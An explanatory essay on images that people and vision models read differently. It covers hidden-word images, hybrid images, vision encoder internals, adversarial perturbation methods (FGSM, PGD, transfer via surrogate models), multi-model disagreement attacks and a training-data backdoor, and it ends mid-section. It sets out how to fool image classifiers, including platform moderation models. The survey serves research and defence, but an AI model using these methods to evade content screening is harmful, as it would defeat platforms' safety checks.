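# Images that people and vision models read differently: hidden and adversarial content in the age of image generators

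## How people and vision models take in an image

A hidden-content image is a natural-looking scene whose large-scale arrangement also forms a word, a symbol or a figure. People and computer vision models read such images differently, as they do several other kinds of picture. This matters because online platforms use models to screen uploaded pictures, and many people now ask a model what a picture shows instead of looking closely themselves.

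A well-known example shows seven people in evening dress walking down a brightly lit city street. Know Your Meme's *Hidden Imagery In AI Art* traces it to a Reddit user named 3deal, who posted it on September 18, 2023; a repost on X that day drew 3.5 million views. The street is the carrier scene, the ordinary scene visible at first glance. The walkers' dark clothing also spells the word OBEY, which viewers can see by squinting at the picture or shrinking it, as Whiddington (2023) explained in *A New A.I.-Generation Technique Can Create Hypnotic Optical Art*. The picture was made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which is a program that produces a new picture from a written description. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. An added network called ControlNet made it follow the layout of a supplied picture.

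Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. Given pictures of this sort, they mostly describe only the carrier scene. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who reproduce the OBEY street at the start of *Hate in Plain Sight*, made 260 similar pictures containing digits and asked nine VLMs to name the hidden message. The best, Gemini 2, succeeded 9.5% of the time. Newer models still do far worse than people. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *GestaltBench*, which includes 394 scenes with a hidden English word, and tested eleven models on it, including GPT-5.5. The best model named 8.38% of the words, and people named 82.86%. The human figure comes from only about 35 answers by seven people, but no plausible error would close a gap of 74 points.

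Models can also detect what people miss. In the same benchmark, a program reduced photographs of animals to scattered black-and-white contour fragments. GLM-5V-Turbo, a model from Z.AI, named the animal in 88.24% of these images, compared with 71.43% for people, but there were so few human answers that the true lead could be much smaller. Models also respond to pixel changes too faint for people to notice. In a perturbed image, someone has computed such changes so that the model reports, for example, a dog where people see a cat.

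Two models can also read the same image differently. GPT-4o identified 47.35% of the 321 animals that Pu and colleagues had redrawn in typed symbols, while GLM-5V-Turbo, which did best on the benchmark as a whole, identified none. GPT-4o transcribed all 107 mirrored English sentences but none of the 107 mirrored Chinese phrases, while GLM-5V-Turbo transcribed 67 of the Chinese phrases. Checking a picture with one model is therefore a limited guide to how another will read it.

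### Spatial frequency and hybrid images

Squinting reveals the word because it removes the picture's fine detail and leaves the large shapes. The two differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Large shapes, such as a pale sky over a dark street, have low frequencies, while fine detail, such as hair or brickwork, has high ones. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per image. One cycle runs from light to dark and back, so a picture with 16 evenly spaced dark stripes has a frequency of 16 cycles per image. The Fourier transform splits any picture into components of different frequencies, and its inverse puts them back together. A low-pass filter, such as blurring, keeps the large shapes and removes the fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse.

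Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, used the two filters to build a single still picture with two readings. Their recipe is short:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

Here I₁ is the picture meant to be seen from afar, I₂ is the one meant to be seen up close, G₁ is a low-pass filter, and 1 − G₂ is a high-pass filter. Each picture is multiplied by its filter frequency by frequency, after the Fourier transform. Both filters fade out gradually, and the cut-off of each is the frequency at which it lets through half the amplitude. In one example, I₁ fades out around 16 cycles per image and I₂ comes in around 24. If the two filters overlap much, the result looks muddled at close range. With less overlap, one hybrid looks like a tiger at reading distance and a cheetah from a few meters away.

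Distance changes which picture people see in a hybrid image because the eye responds to cycles per degree of visual angle, and an image fills a smaller angle the farther away it is. People detect faint contrast best at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree, according to the human reference curve in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) puts the finest resolution people can use at 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, since a cycle needs at least two pixels. From half a meter, a hybrid 20 centimeters wide with the cut-offs above fills about 23 degrees. The coarse picture then lies mostly below 0.7 cycles per degree, while the fine one starts at about 1 and extends through the range of best sensitivity. From 5 meters, the hybrid fills 2.3 degrees. The coarse picture then reaches up to 7 cycles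 per degree and covers the range of best sensitivity, while the fine one starts above 10, where sensitivity is falling. Detail finer than roughly 110 cycles per image is no longer visible at that distance.

That explains why the tiger disappears at a distance, but not why the cheetah disappears up close, where its coarse blobs are still visible. Oliva and colleagues attribute this to perceptual grouping, the tendency to organize what is in view into the simplest coherent objects. If the edges of the fine picture line up with the blobs of the coarse one, the viewer takes the blobs for shading. In another of their hybrids, a motorcycle becomes the shadows around a bicycle. They report that once a viewer has seen one picture, it is almost impossible to switch deliberately to the other without moving. The OBEY street probably works the same way, with viewers up close taking the dark strokes of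 the letters for clothes.

A hybrid combines two unrelated pictures, whereas a generator draws a single coherent scene whose light and dark areas also form the word. In the generated image, the fine detail and the coarse shape therefore belong to the same objects.

What people see in a hybrid image depends on viewing time and task as well as distance. In earlier experiments that Oliva and colleagues describe, people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse scene, while people who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. When viewers were shown a hybrid face for 50 milliseconds and asked for its emotion, they went by the coarse face, but when asked for its gender, they used the coarse and fine faces equally often. Viewers in these experiments did not notice that there were two pictures. People can miss a reading that is in plain view, as a model does when it reports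 only the street.

### From pixels to an answer

For a vision model, the nearest equivalent of viewing distance is the size to which software scales a picture before the model receives it. A row of n pixels can hold at most n/2 cycles, so a picture scaled down to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, keeps detail up to 112 cycles per image, and one scaled down to 64 by 64 keeps detail up to 32. Scaling down therefore acts as a low-pass filter, as Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. The hybrid with cut-offs at 16 and 24 would lose most of its fine picture at 64 pixels and keep both pictures at 224. A word that stretches across a whole scene is coarse enough to survive at either size, so when a model fails to report OBEY, the word was probably still in its input.

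Next the model cuts the picture into patches. The method comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), whose *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to pictures. An image of height H and width W in square patches of side P gives

N = HW / P²

patches. For a 224-pixel image and 14-pixel patches that is 16 by 16, or 256. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 color values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a shorter or longer list of a fixed length, 1,024 numbers in the version called Large. To each list it adds a second learned list that marks the patch's position. Nothing else at this stage records the layout of the picture, and the model has to learn during training which patches are neighbors.

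The lists then pass through the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into lists of numbers the rest of the model can use. The Large version has 24 layers. In each, an operation called self-attention updates every patch's list with a weighted mix of information from all the patches, and the weights depend on what the patches contain. The encoder would have to assemble a hidden word in these layers. If four letters run across the full width of the picture, each letter is about four patches wide, and a single patch shows only a sleeve or a piece of wet pavement, so the letter appears only when many patches are combined. The encoder can combine them because self-attention connects every patch with every other from the first layer on, but whether it does depends on what its training rewarded.

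For many encoders that training was CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. An image encoder and a text encoder each reduce their input to one embedding, a list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text, so that similar things lie close together. Closeness here is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in this case), computes the similarity s of all N × N combinations of image and text, and adjusts both encoders to raise it for the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. For image i the penalty is

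−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the texts j in the batch and τ is a learned scaling factor. A matching penalty applies to each text across all the images, and the loss averages the two. The penalty is small when the image lies much closer to its own text than to anyone else's. An encoder does well at this if it captures whatever people tend to write about pictures, and Qu and colleagues point out that captions mostly describe what is most salient in them. Someone who posts a street scene writes about the street.

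A moderation classifier, a model that labels an image as allowed or not allowed, can work directly from such an encoder's output. A VLM adds a projector and a language model. The projector is a small network that converts the encoder's lists into visual tokens, which are lists in the same format as the ones that stand for words in the language model. In the Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families, the projector also merges each block of two by two tokens into one, according to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). The language model takes in these tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. Some recent models skip a stage. Gemma-4-12B, for example, has no separate vision encoder, and its patches go into the language model after a single simple conversion.

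### Why two models give different answers

Resolution is the cause with the clearest evidence. Gavrikov and colleagues made 1,680 hybrids from photographs of 16 kinds of object, with a sharp boundary between coarse and fine detail at about 34 cycles per image, and had people and VLMs pick the one label that fitted best. When people chose one of the two objects, they chose the coarse one 79.5% of the time. No model exceeded 61.0%, and the models differed by family. InternVL3.5-8B leaned toward the coarse object (60.4%) and Gemma-4-E4B toward the fine one (42.1% coarse). The researchers then kept Gemma-4-E4B's weights and the question the same and changed only the maximum number of visual tokens per image. Lowering it from 1,120 to 280 raised the share of coarse choices from 42.1% to 60.5%, and lowering it to 70 raised the share to 80.5%, about the human level. With fewer tokens, each had to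 cover a larger area, so fine detail averaged out, much as it does for a person who steps back.

The human figure in this experiment deserves some caution because people answered on their own devices, mostly with small screens, and a small picture favors the coarse reading. The boundary between coarse and fine detail matters even more. With the boundary at about 11 cycles per image, all four main models almost always chose the fine object, and at about 67 they chose the coarse one more than 92% of the time. A model's or person's preference therefore depends on the particular pictures and conditions. The token experiment does show, however, that a setting most users never change can reverse a model's answer.

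Despite the reversal, Gemma-4-E4B put nearly all its probability on one of the two objects at every token setting. The four main models also seldom mentioned both halves of a hybrid when asked to describe the picture freely.

Encoders are a second source of both difference and agreement. Qu and colleagues found CLIP-trained encoders in the LLaVA and CogVLM families of VLMs and in two open-source moderation classifiers, so these systems are likely to share blind spots even though different teams built them. But a different encoder does not guarantee a different reading. Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate encoder, chose the coarse object 44.1% of the time, close to the 42.1% for a smaller model in the same family. The two may behave similarly because they share training data or because they divide pictures equally finely; the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

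Training data is the hardest cause to establish, because developers rarely publish it. GPT-4o scored perfectly on mirrored English and zero on mirrored Chinese, apparently because of its training data, but nobody has retrained the model to check. Some models also differ from people on much simpler images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* measured how well models detect plain patterns at each spatial frequency. Some models had sensitivity curves that peaked at middle frequencies, as people's do, and others had flat or steadily sloping curves.

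Preprocessing can make a model behave more like people as well as less like them. Wolff and colleagues slightly blurred pictures before giving them to a large CLIP-type model and measured error consistency, the degree to which the model and people make mistakes on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce. Blurring raised it from 0.28 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to the image generator Imagen, and other researchers had credited its generative training. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and the CLIP-type model, which had no generative training, reached 0.35 when Wolff and colleagues shrank its pictures the same way. The people had seen each picture for only 200 milliseconds, though, so the blur brings the model closer to how people respond after a glance than after a long look.

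## 2013 to 2019: small pixel changes that fool image classifiers

Changes much fainter than blurring can also alter a model's answer if someone computes them from the model itself. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported discovering this in image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labeled correctly, and computed a faint change for each. AlexNet then labeled every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich. The typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Szegedy and colleagues called these altered images adversarial examples, and most of the literature uses that name.

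To make a picture x come out as a chosen class l, they looked for the smallest change r for which the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l. Finding the very smallest is hard, so they minimized a simpler quantity:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is the penalty used in training, and it is small when the classifier is confident that the label is l. The number c sets how much the size of the change counts, and they adjusted it to find a faint change that still produced l. Training adjusts the network's weights, but this method keeps them fixed and adjusts the picture instead.

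Random noise fools classifiers far less than computed changes do. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the images that fool a classifier are so rare that random noise seldom produces one, but spread so widely that every ordinary image has one nearby.

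### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. Classifiers respond to their input in a nearly linear way, and a picture has a great many pixel values. Consider a fully linear model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "dog". If no value may change by more than ε, the most effective change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score rises by

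ε · m · n

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of m = 0.01 and each value changes by one brightness step, ε = 1/255, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, the score then typically moves by ε · m · √n, or about 0.015.

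Suppose the score is the log-odds of "dog", the natural logarithm of the probability that the picture shows a dog divided by the probability that it doesn't. The aligned changes could then take the model from 5% sure to 95% sure, while the random ones would take it only to about 5.07%. To match the aligned changes, random ones would have to shift each value by about 388 brightness steps, but there are only 255 between black and white. The effect also depends on the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so with the same weights an aligned one-step change would move its score by only 0.03, which is probably part of the reason experiments on digits use much larger changes.

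Real classifiers are not linear, but many consist largely of units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network responds along a straight line. Designers favor such units because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear in the neighborhood of a given picture, which gives a formula for the change η in one step:

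η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss for picture x with its true label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by the full ε. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in every training step.

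This fast gradient sign method made GoogLeNet, another leading classifier, label a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. On MNIST, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range caused one network to misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of the perturbed digits wrong.

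The success of a method that needs so little computation supports the linear account, but other results limit it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of 63 to 69% for one-step images on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with ε from 2 to 32 brightness steps. If the response were a straight line over that whole range, a change 16 times larger should do much more damage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account more directly and found that the network's response bends more often along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions, while the linear account assumes that it hardly bends there at all. Many small effects can still add up along a bent path if the bends do not cancel them, so this addition can explain why tiny changes matter even if a straight line only roughly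 describes a real network.

### Repeated steps and adversarial training

If the slope changes along the way, it makes sense to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the basis of both attack and defense. Each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where L is the loss, xᵗ is the picture after t steps and α is the size of a step. The projection Π enforces the limit: if a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original, Π brings it back to the limit. To steer the picture toward a particular wrong class, an attacker uses that class's label and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it. The usual name is projected gradient descent, or PGD.

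Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points near each of a few images. The searches ended at many different perturbed images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence, but not proof, that other gradient-based methods would seldom find perturbed images with much higher loss, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those methods too.

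Adversarial training puts perturbed images into the training itself. It looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss under the worst allowed change δ:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD alters each batch of training pictures to fool the current network, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network labels those pictures correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with one-step images and cut a network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when ε is large, networks trained on one-step images can learn to resist only those images and still be fooled by PGD. They used PGD, with ε set to 8 brightness steps, to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered pictures, 56.1% of one-step images and 45.8% of images from 20 steps of PGD. The same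 design with ordinary training correctly labeled 95.2% of unaltered pictures, so PGD training gave partial protection but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

PGD is still the standard test of defenses and is commonly used in adversarial training, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial training still takes a lot of computation and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that images perturbed to fool ordinary classifiers can also fool the vision encoders of VLMs.

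### Why a perturbed image works on other models

All these methods need the model's weights, and a platform has little reason to publish those of its moderation classifier. An attacker can instead compute the perturbed image on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and hope that it also fools the platform's classifier. When an image fools a model it was not computed for, this is called transfer.

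Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer in 2013. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half, then trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third, with the same design as the first, on the other half. The second network misclassified 26.2% of the digits perturbed to fool the first, and the third misclassified 5.9%, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by roughly 60%, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused errors under 3% of the time.

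The linear example gives nearly the same pattern. Suppose two models have weights that are all the same size but agree in sign on only 60% of the pixels. An image aimed at the first model pushes the second model's score the intended way on those 60% and the opposite way on the other 40%. The net effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the full one, so the second score moves by about 1.2 instead of 5.9, which is still almost 80 times the typical effect of random changes. Changing each value by five brightness steps instead of one restores the full 5.9. Because a picture changes class only when its score crosses a threshold, moderately larger changes can cause many more errors, as they did with the digits.

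On this view, perturbed images lie along broad directions that many models share, so the tiny pockets proposed in the 2013 paper aren't needed to explain them. This may also explain why different models make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread a perturbed digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Combining models offers little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks, and the average was wrong on 87.9% of digits perturbed to fool just one of them and 91.1% of digits perturbed to fool all twelve. Adversarial training did better against transfer, but the results depended a good deal on the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbed images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy on PGD images computed for a copy with ordinary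 training, almost as high as on unaltered pictures, but 64.2% on images computed for a second adversarially trained copy.

### Real but fragile features

The example does not explain why two models should agree on more than half of the pixels in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models trained on similar pictures learn the same real patterns, some of which people cannot see. By a feature they mean any function f that turns a picture into a number, for instance one for how furry it looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

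E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

That is, its value tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust, helps predict an image's class, but small pixel changes can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the class equally well.

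Their main experiment used deliberately wrong labels. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, perturbed the picture until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and then labeled it as that class. A person looking through this set would see, say, an obvious dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network on the set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. With targets chosen at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

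In a stricter version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could recognize in the training pictures was associated with the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the stricter one. In the stricter version, the network can hardly have learned the correct classes from anything except the faint changes, so these changes must contain information that also holds for real dogs and cats.

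If the explanation is right, perturbed images should transfer best between classifiers that rely on the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter set, which they had computed with one classifier. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by perturbed images made with that classifier. This result fits the explanation, although five designs is a small sample.

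In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations had added some robust features to the relabeled pictures. He trained a simple classifier using only features he could show were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-target set, so robust features account for part of that result. On the stricter set it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing, so the test did not undermine that version of the experiment.

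*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that perturbed images can also fool a classifier without containing useful features. Nakkiran's method pushes a picture toward a wrong class for one network while pushing it toward the correct class for ten others. His images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for ordinary PGD images. When he repeated the relabeling experiment, a network trained on his images classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all perturbed images to features. They also argued, it seems correctly, that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link they had drawn between useful features and transfer,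 since his images lack those features and fail to transfer. His images are also an early example of pictures that two models classify differently, which other researchers have since built on purpose.

There is less agreement on how real the fragile features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built training sets that contained only robust or only fragile features and used them to train networks by different methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a network that learned from labels kept 64.5% of its normal accuracy when it had only fragile features. A network trained by contrastive learning, which compares altered copies of pictures and needs no labels, kept 7.4%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. Perturbed images also transferred poorly between networks with different training methods. Li and colleagues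 concluded that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. However, the comparison somewhat favors learning from labels, because they extracted the features from networks trained that way, and other methods may have fragile features of their own. The result suggests that when one model is used to check another, a different training method may help more than a different design.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of things that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

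Gorton and Lewis propose that these attacks exploit overlaps between features inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which represents each picture as a list of 512 numbers but distinguishes 1,000 classes. An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can activate many features a little, so that their small overlaps with one target feature add up, much as the pixel changes do in the linear example. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that those with more overlap were more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real classifier they could test only the second effect, and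 only indirectly. Their proposal is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, since the overlapping features may well be useful ones. They acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted explanation.

### Whether people are affected

If the faint changes carry real information about dogs and cats, people might respond to it too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed each change on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates the blur of peripheral vision. In the main test, they changed pixels by up to 32 brightness steps, enough for people to notice but generally not enough to mislead anyone who had time to look. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by masking patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

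As a control, the researchers turned the computed change upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped change added the same amount of noise but altered two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more errors when the change was the right way up. In a further test, with changes of up to 40 steps, neither available answer was correct. Participants might see an airplane, perturbed toward "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the class the change was aimed at more often than chance, so the changes did more than make pictures harder to see.

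The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same brief-viewing experiment, with matching numbers of participants, and puts the rise in errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points. The researchers also repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, and participants erred on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. This suggests that changes of this size mislead people partly by covering up useful parts of the picture.

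Two other studies disagree about whether people can predict a machine's answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people often could, even for images that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options. People had apparently made educated guesses from superficial cues such as color. Many of the images were visibly strange, so neither study settles whether people can predict a machine's answer when the changes to an ordinary photograph are faint.

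Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps influence people who have unlimited viewing time. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed toward a different class that the photograph did not show. For example, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelet looked more like a cat. Across the four sizes of change, people picked the version that matched the question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. A general preference for the cleaner or sharper version could not explain this, because the same pair appeared with questions about both classes.

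In a separate comparison, people found changes computed on a transformer more convincing than changes computed on a convolutional network, an older design that applies small filters across the picture. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, so people may have been responding to slight changes in shape. With changes of only 2 brightness steps, participants chose the matching version on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network not used to compute the changes chose the matching version on 85.3% of trials.

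## 2018 to 2023: images built to make models disagree

An attacker with access to several models can make them give different answers for the same image, even though adversarial images often transfer, causing different models to make the same mistake. In *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed perturbing a single image so that each model assigns it to a different class. They gave the example of a road sign that a person reads as "right turn", one model as "stop" and another as "left turn". They tested the method on MNIST digits and reported a 100% success rate.

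### A different target for each model

Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, minimized a sum over all N models:

J(x) = Σᵢ ‖ pᵢ(x) − tᵢ ‖²

Here pᵢ(x) is the list of probabilities that model i assigns to the classes. The list tᵢ has a 1 for the class the attacker wants from model i and a 0 for every other class. A model adds 0 to the sum if it gives its target class a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives another class a probability of 1. Each change to the picture follows the combined gradient of all the models.

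The attacker leaves a model unaffected by setting that model's target to the true class. *Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) covers this case, where a "friendly" classifier still labels the image correctly.

Khan and colleagues tested whether perturbed images could make nearly identical models disagree. They trained five networks on MNIST with the same design, images and procedure, so that only the random starting weights differed. Each network classified at least 95% of the test digits correctly. They then took four of the networks and 25 images of a zero. For each image and each of the 15 possible groups of one to four networks, they looked for a perturbed version that the group would read as a 9 and the remaining networks as a 0. They found one in every case. They also succeeded when each network in the group had its own randomly chosen wrong digit.

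Khan and colleagues suggested that the networks may rely on very different features, but the linear example from the previous section shows that a small difference could be enough to make models disagree. In that example, the two models' weights have the same sign for 60% of the pixel values. Suppose an attacker changes only the other 40%, by one brightness step each. The first model's score for "dog" rises by 0.4 × 5.9, or about 2.4, and the second model's score falls by the same amount. If both models started at 50%, the first now gives "dog" a probability of 91% and the second gives it 9%.

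The attacker can also fool the first model without affecting the second, by also changing two-thirds of the pixel values on which the models agree. That raises both scores by 2.4, which returns the second model's score to its starting point and brings the first model's total rise to 4.7, enough to take it from 5% confidence to 86%. Even if the models agreed on 90% of the values, changing the remaining 10% by four steps each would separate their scores as much as before. Models can therefore be very similar and still disagree about an image computed for that purpose.

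*Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets* (Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2020) extended the result to photographs and to six public networks trained on ImageNet. One photograph shows a Gila monster, a large lizard. After a change too faint to notice, the six networks labeled it a bison, a balloon, a pole, an acorn, a washbasin and a custard apple. All the attempts succeeded, and the average change per pixel value was under 1% of the brightness range. The change was smallest when the networks could all give the same plausible wrong label. But making their labels conflict as much as possible did not consistently require a larger change than making them all give the same far-fetched label.

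Megyeri and colleagues found that three networks with different designs needed somewhat larger changes than three versions of one design. This is the opposite of what they expected and of the linear example, in which similar models are harder to separate. Network size does not explain the result, because the three different designs were also the smaller networks, and smaller networks were generally easier to fool individually.

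These methods need the weights of every model they target, and their effect on other models is hard to control. When Khan and colleagues built images to fool one network but not a second, a third network that was not used to build them gave the true digit an average probability of 0.78. That figure was 0.84 after an ordinary attack on one network, so sparing the second network did not protect the third.

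An attacker who controls the training data can also make models disagree. In *Multi-Targeted Backdoor*, Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020) trained several models on data containing a trigger, so that the models each assigned a different class to any picture with that trigger.

### Controversial stimuli

*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) tested which models come closest to classifying images as people do. Accurate models give mostly the same answers to ordinary test images, so those images do little to distinguish between them. The researchers instead synthesized controversial stimuli, images to which two models give clearly different answers, and asked people what they saw.

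Suppose model A should find a 7 in the image and model B a 3. The score to maximize is

c(x) = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that image x contains a 7 according to model A. Each model rates each digit separately, so it can report both digits or neither. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is 0.7. Because the score is the smallest term, a very confident answer from one model cannot make up for a hesitant answer from the other.

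The synthesis starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a smoothed version of this score. The image does not have to stay close to any photograph or real digit, so the search can reach pictures unlike anything in the training data. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

Every such image is an adversarial example for at least one of the two models, in the sense that the model gets it wrong. If the image shows only a 7, B is wrong, and if it shows only a 3, A is wrong. If it shows both digits or neither, both are wrong. The researchers therefore don't need to know the right answer to compute the image, whereas the usual methods assume that a small change doesn't change the right answer.

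An ordinary adversarial example does not always make two models disagree, because it can fool both in the same way. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial MNIST images revealed a difference between the models being compared. Images computed to fool one model are therefore an inefficient way to find disagreements.

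#### Handwritten digits

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models. Some were discriminative models, which learn only to label pictures, and two of these had undergone adversarial training. Others were generative models, which learn what pictures of each class look like. One generative model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), has a separate network for each digit, which learns to compress and redraw examples of that digit. ABS classifies a picture by how well each of the ten networks accounts for it. A simpler generative model compares the picture's pixels with those of the training examples.

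For each of the 36 pairs of models, the researchers tried to make one image for every ordered pair of different digits, 90 in all. They chose 20 images per pair of models, for a total of 720, and added 100 ordinary MNIST digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Like the models, they could give high ratings to several digits or to none. The researchers scored each model by correlating its probabilities with each person's ratings, then averaging the 30 correlations.

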